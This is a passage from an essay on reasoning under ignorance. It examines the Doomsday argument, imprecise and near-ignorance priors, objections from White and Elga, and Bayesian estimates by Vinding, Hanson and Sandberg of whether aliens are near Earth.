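Fighting, captured documents and repair records gave the Allies a rough substitute for a random sample of tanks, but no similar process selected our birth ranks from all those that will ever exist.

The tank estimates also covered only the tanks Germany had already built. In 1940 the Allies couldn't have captured a tank from 1944. If they had treated the serial numbers they found in 1940 as a random sample of all the tanks Germany would ever build, they would have concluded that production was almost over. Similarly, the birth ranks of everyone alive today are close to the number of people born so far, whether humanity is about to die out or has barely begun.

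Brewer and colleagues reply that the argument doesn't need a real draw. When a prize is behind one of three doors, we can give each door a probability of 1/3 without believing that anyone chose the door at random. In their version, a professor writes a program that draws conclusions from its user's memories. The professor can't predict who will use the program, so if N people will ever exist, each gets a probability of 1/N.

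This justifies the equal probabilities for someone in the professor's position, who doesn't know when the user lives. People disagree about whether we should reason as if we had once been in that position.

A better argument for the rule starts by supposing that every person who ever lives predicts that the total number of people will be less than 20 times their own birth rank. However many people there turn out to be, all but the first 5% will be right. But if humanity has a long enough future, we are among that 5%, so we can't use the rule's overall success rate to decide whether to trust it now.

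The same applies to Gott's test of his formula. In *Space Longevity*, Gott reports that it gave the right range for 94.55% of the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993, with one case undecided. This is a good result, but it mostly shows that the date wasn't unusual. A rule can be right for 95% of a group and still be a poor guide to individual members. For example, Gott's rule gives a 90-year-old a 50% chance of living to at least 180.

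Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, accepts that Gott's proposal contains "a grain of truth" but denies that it works universally. Gott also set limits on it, writing that a wedding guest shouldn't use it to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests are there specifically to see the beginning.

Another objection is that we were more likely to exist if more people will ever live. Multiplying the likelihood by N to account for this cancels the 1/N, so we can infer from our rank r only that the total is at least r. The statistician Radford Neal reached the same likelihood by conditioning on everything he knew about himself, but not on having been selected from a group.

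Neal also objected that the 1/N likelihood leads some people to strange conclusions. If a disaster leaves one survivor, she has rank 1 counting backwards from the end, so by the argument she should conclude that few people lived before her. Brewer and colleagues accept this, but point out that she would already know a great deal about the past population, and a factor of 1/N hardly changes a strong prior. If we have good evidence about humanity's future, the factor hardly changes our prior either, and our prediction comes mostly from that evidence.

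They also consider the choice of group. If we counted all members of the genus *Homo* instead of only modern humans, our rank would be higher and the argument would predict a larger total, but that total would be for *Homo*. They conclude that the choice doesn't matter as long as the group is large enough for the question. It still matters to anyone asking how long "we" will last, because they have to decide who counts as "we".

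### Having no evidence and having evidence against

*The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2014) explains a more general objection, which the philosopher John Norton made in papers published in 2008 and 2010. Norton argued that a probability distribution can't distinguish having no evidence for a claim from having evidence against it.

Suppose someone asks whether *The Tempest* has exactly 16,633 words. If we think 20,000 lengths are possible and have no reason to prefer any of them, the principle of indifference gives this length a probability of 1/20,000. We might give a similar probability to the claim that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay for *Forbidden Planet*, a 1956 film based on the play. We would be astonished to learn that he wrote the screenplay, but not that the play has 16,633 words.

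The low probability can then make a weak theory look well supported. Suppose a theory implies that the play has between 16,600 and 16,699 words, with each length equally likely. If the play has 16,633 words, the theory made that number 200 times as probable as our original distribution did. Norton doesn't consider this real support, because the 1/20,000 expressed only our ignorance.

A defender of ordinary probabilities could reply that the theory deserves some credit because it made a narrow prediction that came true. If the theory was a wild guess, its low prior probability will keep it from becoming credible. This reply works well when we have a sensible prior for the theory, but is less helpful when that prior also comes from ignorance.

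Norton wanted to represent complete ignorance with a separate value, I. If a claim has value I, so does its denial. If two incompatible claims both have value I, so does the claim that one of them is true, as long as other possibilities remain. Probabilities can't behave this way, because the probabilities of incompatible claims add up. But Norton admitted he knew of no adequate theory of this kind, and it is unclear how evidence would change a value of I.

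### A committee of priors

Benétreau-Dupin prefers imprecise probability, which represents a person's beliefs with a set of priors instead of one. The person updates each prior by Bayes' theorem and believes only what all the resulting distributions have in common. If their probabilities for a claim range from 0 to 1, the person has no view about it.

He applies this to the Doomsday argument by replacing the 1/N prior with an infinite set of proper priors on N, each of which falls towards zero as N grows. He suggests a family of Pareto distributions, which have densities proportional to 1/N^(1+a) above some minimum, where a is positive. He concludes that the predictions from these priors have no upper limit, so the set as a whole gives no prediction about how many people will ever live.

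Whether this works depends on which priors are in the set. If they are Pareto distributions with shape a and a minimum at or below our rank r, the posterior mean of N is r(1+a)/a. This grows without limit as a approaches zero, so the set puts no upper bound on the *expected* total. If a = 0.01, the mean is 101 times our rank, but the 95% upper limit is only 19.4 times it. That limit is r × 20^(1/(1+a)), which is below 20r for every prior in the set, so they all support the Doomsday argument's main claim.

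To avoid this, the set must also include members who were already sure that the total would be enormous. One member might start at a quadrillion people and another at a quintillion, with no highest starting point. Benétreau-Dupin's conditions allow such priors. But then the set gives no prediction, because our birth rank couldn't change those members' minds.

His solution also still assumes that our birth rank is a random draw. Each rank has a probability of 1/N under every prior in the set, so every prior that spreads its probability over more than one total shifts towards smaller totals. Someone who doubts the random draw has to question the likelihood, which adding more priors doesn't change.

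### A set of priors that can learn

The most complete form of ignorance would be a set containing every possible prior. Benétreau-Dupin rejects it because we could never learn anything from data by using it. If none of 20 patients has a side effect, a Beta(1,000,000, 1) prior still gives an estimate that almost everyone will have it. Testing more patients would lower that estimate, but the set always contains other priors that keep the estimate near 1. The range of estimates therefore stays at 0 to 1 however many patients we test.

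The statistician Peter Walley proposed a compromise called near-ignorance. For an unknown share, we can use all the beta priors in which a + b equals a fixed number s. Their means cover the whole range from 0 to 1, so the set begins with no opinion about the share. After k positives in n trials, the posterior means range from

k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s)

If we choose s = 2 and see no positives in 20 trials, the estimates run from 0 to 2/22, or 9.1%. The flat prior's estimate of 1/22 is the midpoint. After 20,000 trials with no positives, the upper end falls to 0.01%, but the lower end is still zero.

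The set's estimates change with the data because s limits how much data it takes to move any of its members. But we have to choose s, and the table shows how much the choice affects some of the earlier examples.

| Data | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 patients | 0% to 4.8% | 0% to 9.1% | 0% to 33% |
| 2 of 3 interstellar objects | 50% to 75% | 40% to 80% | 15% to 92% |
| 200 of 300 interstellar objects | 66.4% to 66.8% | 66.2% to 66.9% | 64.5% to 67.7% |

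With a small sample, the choice of s largely determines the width of the range, much as the choice of prior determined the single estimate. But reporting a range of 40% to 80% for the interstellar objects shows the uncertainty that a single estimate of 60% would hide.

### Objections to imprecise probabilities

Norton thought a set of priors was a convenient fiction. He wrote that when many beliefs are possible, ignorance is "the maintaining of none of them", not holding them all at once. Benétreau-Dupin replied that a person represented by such a set holds only the beliefs that all its priors share.

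Defenders of single priors have different objections. In 2010 the philosopher Roger White described a puzzle about a fair coin. Suppose we have no idea whether *The Tempest* has more than 16,000 words, but a friend knows. She writes "more" on one side of the coin and "not more" on the other, putting the true answer on the heads side. She then hides which side is heads. We toss the coin, and it lands with "more" facing up.

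We now know that the coin landed heads if and only if the play has more than 16,000 words, so the two claims must have the same probability. Before the toss, the probability of heads was 1/2, while our probability for the claim about the play ranged from 0 to 1. If each committee member updates by Bayes' theorem, the probability of heads now also ranges from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the coin had shown "not more". White found it absurd that we should lose our confidence in a fair coin whichever side it shows.

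The philosopher James Joyce, who defends imprecise probabilities, accepted this result. Once we see the word, whether the coin landed heads depends on something we know nothing about, so he thought our opinion about heads should become just as vague. His answer is reasonable, but it means that an observation can make us less certain about something without giving us any evidence against it.

White also defended the principle of indifference against the cube factory. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides up to 2 feet long. We seem to have no more reason to expect a side below 1 foot than one above it, or the reverse. The same seems true of a face below 1 square foot and one of 1 to 2 square feet. A side below 1 foot means a face below 1 square foot, and a side above 1 foot means a face of 1 to 4 square feet. So a face of 1 to 4 square feet is no more plausible than one of 1 to 2, which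 is clearly wrong. White reached this contradiction without using probabilities, so he concluded that the mistake lies in our judgements about what the evidence favours, not in the principle that turns those judgements into probabilities. If he is right, critics can't blame the principle alone, but we still don't know which judgement to give up.

In the same year, Adam Elga raised a problem about betting. Suppose someone offers us two bets on a claim we have no opinion about. One bet costs us $10 if the claim is true and pays $15 if it is false, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But some committee members dislike the first bet and others dislike the second, so if the bets come one at a time, the committee might reject both and lose the guaranteed $5. If we know both bets are coming, every member will vote to take the pair. Elga's challenge was to explain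 why a person should have to take the second bet after turning down the first. Someone with a single probability doesn't face this problem, because any probability makes at least one of the bets worth taking.

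## The dispute over whether aliens are already near Earth

Norton worried that a low probability can make ignorance look like evidence against a claim. Some people who think aliens may already be near Earth similarly argue that we know too little to give the idea a tiny probability. The idea is a single hypothesis that is either true or false, with no sample to count and no rate to estimate.

In *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?* (2023), Magnus Vinding asks what could justify being more than 99.99% sure that no advanced aliens, or machines they have sent, are on or around Earth. About ten years earlier, he was so sure of this himself that he planned a short book called *Why We Will Never Encounter Intelligent Extraterrestrial Life*. He now thinks the usual reasons support doubting that aliens are here, but not near-certainty that they aren't, even if we ignore every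 UFO report.

### Three reasons for near-certainty

One reason to doubt that aliens are near Earth is an extremely low prior. If aliens were common enough to have reached us, we might expect to see signs of others in distant galaxies, but we see none. Vinding replies that any aliens nearby could be related to us. If rocks carried early life to several young stars, including the Sun, we could have neighbours even if most of the universe is lifeless.

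We also see distant galaxies as they were long ago. Suppose each region 300 million light years in radius has one civilisation, which arose about 600 million years ago. One could have reached us by now, but we would still see a galaxy a billion light years away as it was before its civilisation existed. The sky could therefore look empty even if a third of civilisations made changes visible from other galaxies.

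Another reason to think intelligence may be rare is that several steps in its evolution seem to have happened only once on Earth. But Vinding suggests that the first species to take such a step may have left no room for others to repeat it. He also says there could be 20 trillion habitable planets within 300 million light years. Even with that many planets, we wouldn't expect to find intelligence on any of them if the chance on each were 10⁻³⁰.

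Another possible reason to think aliens aren't near Earth is that travel between stars is too difficult. Vinding doubts that we can put the chance of an advanced civilisation managing it much below 50%, since it could be millions of years ahead of us. Even if the chance is only 5%, this reason alone can't justify 99.99% confidence.

He thinks most people rely mainly on a third reason, that visiting aliens would be obvious. But aliens might come to learn how life and civilisations develop, perhaps to prepare for meeting rivals later, and interfering could spoil their research. In a poll of 1,243 people by the economist Robin Hanson, more than 65% chose studying us as the most likely main motive for a visit. The poll shows only that people find this motive plausible.

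### Vinding's numbers

Vinding gives a 10% chance that at least one civilisation could have reached us by now, and a 10% chance that it would be here if it could. Multiplying these gives a 1% prior that aliens are near Earth. To check the second figure, he asks whether humans would keep probes around other planets with life if they could, and finds 10% reasonable. He says a prior a few orders of magnitude lower could also be defensible.

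If aliens are here, he gives a 10% chance that they leave no trace, 30% that we occasionally see something truly unusual, and 60% that their presence is obvious. If they aren't here, he gives a 98% chance that we see nothing truly unusual. Seeing nothing therefore lowers the probability to

(0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 0.1%

He gives a 1.5% chance of occasional, truly unusual sightings without aliens, for example because of secret human aircraft. By his figures, if we have had such sightings, the probability that aliens are near Earth rises from 1% to about 17%.

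If aliens near Earth are stealthy, the lack of evidence need not make their presence less likely, but it can't make it much more likely either. Even if they were certain to leave no trace, seeing nothing would raise the probability that they are here from 1% to only 1.02%.

### Hanson's four events

Hanson gets a lower figure by listing what would have to happen. In the story he finds likeliest, life began on some rare planet and spread to the cluster of young stars where the Sun formed. The list has four events:

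1. Life came to Earth in this way.
2. Another star in the cluster produced a long-lived, advanced civilisation long ago.
3. That civilisation stopped itself from expanding, wanted to stop its relatives from expanding too, and came here to wait.
4. While waiting, it causes or allows the kind of encounters that people report as UFOs.

He gives each of the four events at least a 10% chance if the earlier ones have happened, so the chance of all four is at least 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The fourth event concerns what we would see, so Vinding's 1% should be compared with the chance of the first three, which is at least 1 in 1,000.

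Small changes to the factors greatly change the combined probability. If each event had a 3% chance instead of 10%, it would be less than one in a million.

The third event also combines several claims. The civilisation has to prevent all its members from expanding, want to stop its relatives from expanding too, choose not to kill them, travel here and stay. If we count these as five steps, their chances must average 63% for the combined chance to be 10%. Some of the steps are related, since a civilisation that forbids its own expansion has a reason to prevent expansion by others. But an average of 63% across five steps is much harder to accept than 10% for one vague event.

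A list can also make the total too low by leaving out other routes. Hanson's story requires related life from a nearby star, but aliens could have come from elsewhere in the Galaxy or from another galaxy. We would have to add the chances of those stories to the chance of his.

Hanson compares his prior with those in criminal trials. The chance that one particular person tries to kill another in a given hour is less than one in a trillion, yet courts convict people of attempted murder partly on testimony. He is right that a low prior doesn't justify ignoring evidence. But we know that murders happen, and a witness who names the attacker gives very specific evidence.

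### Starting at one in a billion

In *UFOs*, Sandberg (2021) starts with a prior of about one in a billion that aliens are visiting. He thinks intelligent life is very rare, and that if it existed elsewhere, it would probably have spread across the cosmos. He counts the fact that nobody has "paved over" Earth as important evidence.

He then multiplies the odds by a Bayes factor, which is large only if the sightings fit aliens better than they fit the alternatives. A blurry light could be an alien craft, swamp gas, a Chinese drone or, as he puts it, a sapient octopus. He gives the American military's footage a factor of at most 2, which raises the probability to at most 1 in 500 million.

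The table combines the three priors with Sandberg's factor of 2 and with the factor of 20 that follows from Vinding's figures for truly unusual sightings (30% divided by 1.5%).

| Prior that aliens are here | With a Bayes factor of 2 | With a Bayes factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 1 in a billion | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 50 million |
| Hanson's first three events, 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 2% |
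| Vinding, 1 in 100 | 2% | 17% |

The answer depends far more on the prior, which can change it by a factor of ten million, than on the Bayes factor, which changes it by a factor of about ten. Stranger sightings may not be much stronger evidence for aliens. In a forum discussion of Vinding's essay, one reader pointed out that reports of objects with more extreme abilities are less likely to be accurate, even though aliens would be a better explanation if they were.

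Sandberg's prior is low, but evidence could overcome it. If every television channel showed a green blob demanding to meet the UN Secretary General, he would put the chance of a prank or a psychotic episode at about 1 in 1,000, and raise his estimate that aliens are near Earth to two in a million. If his friends saw the same broadcast, he would raise it to perhaps one in ten.

A prior as low as one in a billion is harder to justify. In their paper on the Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues still put the chance of another civilisation in the Galaxy at 0.4% after their most pessimistic update. To get from there to one in a billion, we would have to be very confident about how aliens behave, putting the chance that such a civilisation, if it exists, is secretly here at about one in four million.

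Sandberg admits that his arguments could be wrong. If there is a 1% chance that they are, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that aliens are here in that case, this possibility alone contributes 1 in 100,000 to the overall probability that aliens are here, which is 10,000 times his prior.

Carter and Whitmire disagreed about whether our own existence can count as evidence, and the same question arises when someone argues from the fact that aliens haven't destroyed Earth. Suppose there was a 1% chance that aliens would reach Earth, and that 99% of those who did would have destroyed it. The chance that they are here is then about 0.01% if our survival counts as evidence, and still 1% if it doesn't. Vinding takes our existence as given when he estimates how visiting aliens would behave.

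Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, argues that the presence of aliens near Earth seems improbable mainly because of what we assume about their behaviour. He thinks any advanced civilisation would want to survive, so it might secretly study others and destroy them before they became dangerous. He also says the evidence for a visit needn't be extraordinary, because a visit would overturn no established science. But an event can be consistent with every law of nature and still be very improbable, as when a shuffled deck of cards comes out in perfect order. Lane's scenario makes hidden aliens easier to imagine, but we can't use it to estimate how common they would be.

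### Aliens and everything else

If we divide the possible explanations for a strange light into "aliens" and "not aliens" and have no reason to prefer either, the principle of indifference gives aliens a probability of 1/2. Hanson uses four categories: error, hoax, secret organisations on Earth, and aliens. Applying the principle to those gives aliens a probability of 1/4. If we add angels, faeries, visitors from a fifth dimension and Sandberg's octopuses, the probability falls to 1/8.

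The Sirius example split the absence of life into two possibilities. Dubois, in *The limited expressiveness of single probability measures*, instead splits the presence of life beyond Earth into two, with animals or with only plants, which raises the probability of life to 2/3. In the same way, someone who lists enough kinds of alien visitor can make a visit look almost certain.

In *The Probability of Induction* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made this point with the hair colour of the inhabitants of Saturn. If we give a probability of 1/2 to any claim we know nothing about, then there is a 1/2 chance that their hair is red and a 1/2 chance that it is brown. The chance that it is red or brown must then be 1, but we know just as little about that claim, so we should give it 1/2 as well.

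Vinding and Hanson both give reasons for their figures instead of splitting the possibilities equally. But assigning a 10% chance to something nobody understands has a similar weakness to an equal split. One of Hanson's readers objected that if we have no idea what aliens want, we should think any particular plan very unlikely, because they could have so many others. This is a good objection to Hanson's fourth event, which requires aliens to show themselves a little but not too much. It is weaker against Vinding's broader claim that aliens might be hard to notice, since many different motives could lead to that.

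### The "nontrivial probability gambit"

Vinding argues that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of aliens nearby would deserve attention, because the consequences could be large. The philosopher David Thorstad criticises arguments of this form in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), though his target is longtermism rather than UFOs. Longtermism is the view that we should give high priority to improving the distant future. When Thorstad says that a claim about the future is implausible and has little evidence, some longtermists reply that a 1% chance is enough. He calls this reply the "nontrivial probability gambit".

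Thorstad objects that anyone can name more possibilities with enormous consequences. For example, everyone in the future might be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and he would happily give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. At most 100 incompatible claims can have a 1% chance each, so nearly all detailed stories about the future must be far less likely than that. He concludes that a claim needs a substantial argument before we give it even a 1% chance.

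The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad had criticized, replied that people can reasonably disagree about what is implausible. He said Thorstad is "stacking the deck" if he treats his own low priors as the default and asks everyone else for extensive arguments. Chappell also said that Thorstad had misread him, because he had used the 1% to explain how expected value works, not to show that the probability was that high.

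Thorstad's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show which claims should get the small probabilities. "Aliens are near Earth" covers many stories, so it can be much more probable than any one of them. Vinding also gives arguments for his 1%, so he isn't relying on the gambit alone.

Chappell added that refusing to give any probability in effect gives the possibility zero weight. He had defended this view in an earlier essay about choosing charities, *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think (about trade-offs)* (2024). If we leave something out because we can't measure it precisely, we decide as if it didn't matter. He argues that a rough estimate is usually better.

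Anthony DiGiovanni, a reader of the essay, answered that we have a third option, which is to suspend judgement about the consequences we can't estimate and choose for other reasons. Another reader complained that some estimates are just feelings with numbers attached. A third reader replied that the numbers at least make the feelings easier to criticise.

Even if we agreed on the probability that aliens are already near Earth, we still wouldn't know what to do. Vinding suggests that our behaviour might influence what nearby aliens expect from other civilisations, but he isn't sure whether we should encourage them to prepare for cooperation or for conflict. Until we know which is better, we can't choose between them by multiplying the probability by the size of the consequences.

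### A range instead of a single number

In the same forum discussion, a reader told Vinding that a single figure of 1% was absurd. The reader argued that each step towards an alien visit is uncertain by many orders of magnitude, so a 95% interval, such as from 1 in a quadrillion to 1 in 2, would be more honest. Vinding answered that the 1% was only his estimate if he had to give one number, and that rough numbers still help people reason.

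The reader's range leads to almost the same number. For a single yes-or-no question, someone who is unsure which probability is right can average the candidates. If we treat the reader's interval as the full range and spread our belief evenly over its orders of magnitude, as with a log-uniform prior, the average is

(0.5 − 10⁻¹⁵) / ln(0.5/10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 1.5%

This is slightly higher than Vinding's 1%, even though half of the belief is on values below about 1 in 45 million.

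About 90% of the average comes from values between 5% and 50%. Lowering the bottom of the range from 1 in a quadrillion to 1 in a quintillion reduces the average only slightly, to 1.2%, but lowering the top from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 1 in 28,000. Someone who gives a range therefore still has to defend its upper end, which readers can't see from the single figure of 1%.
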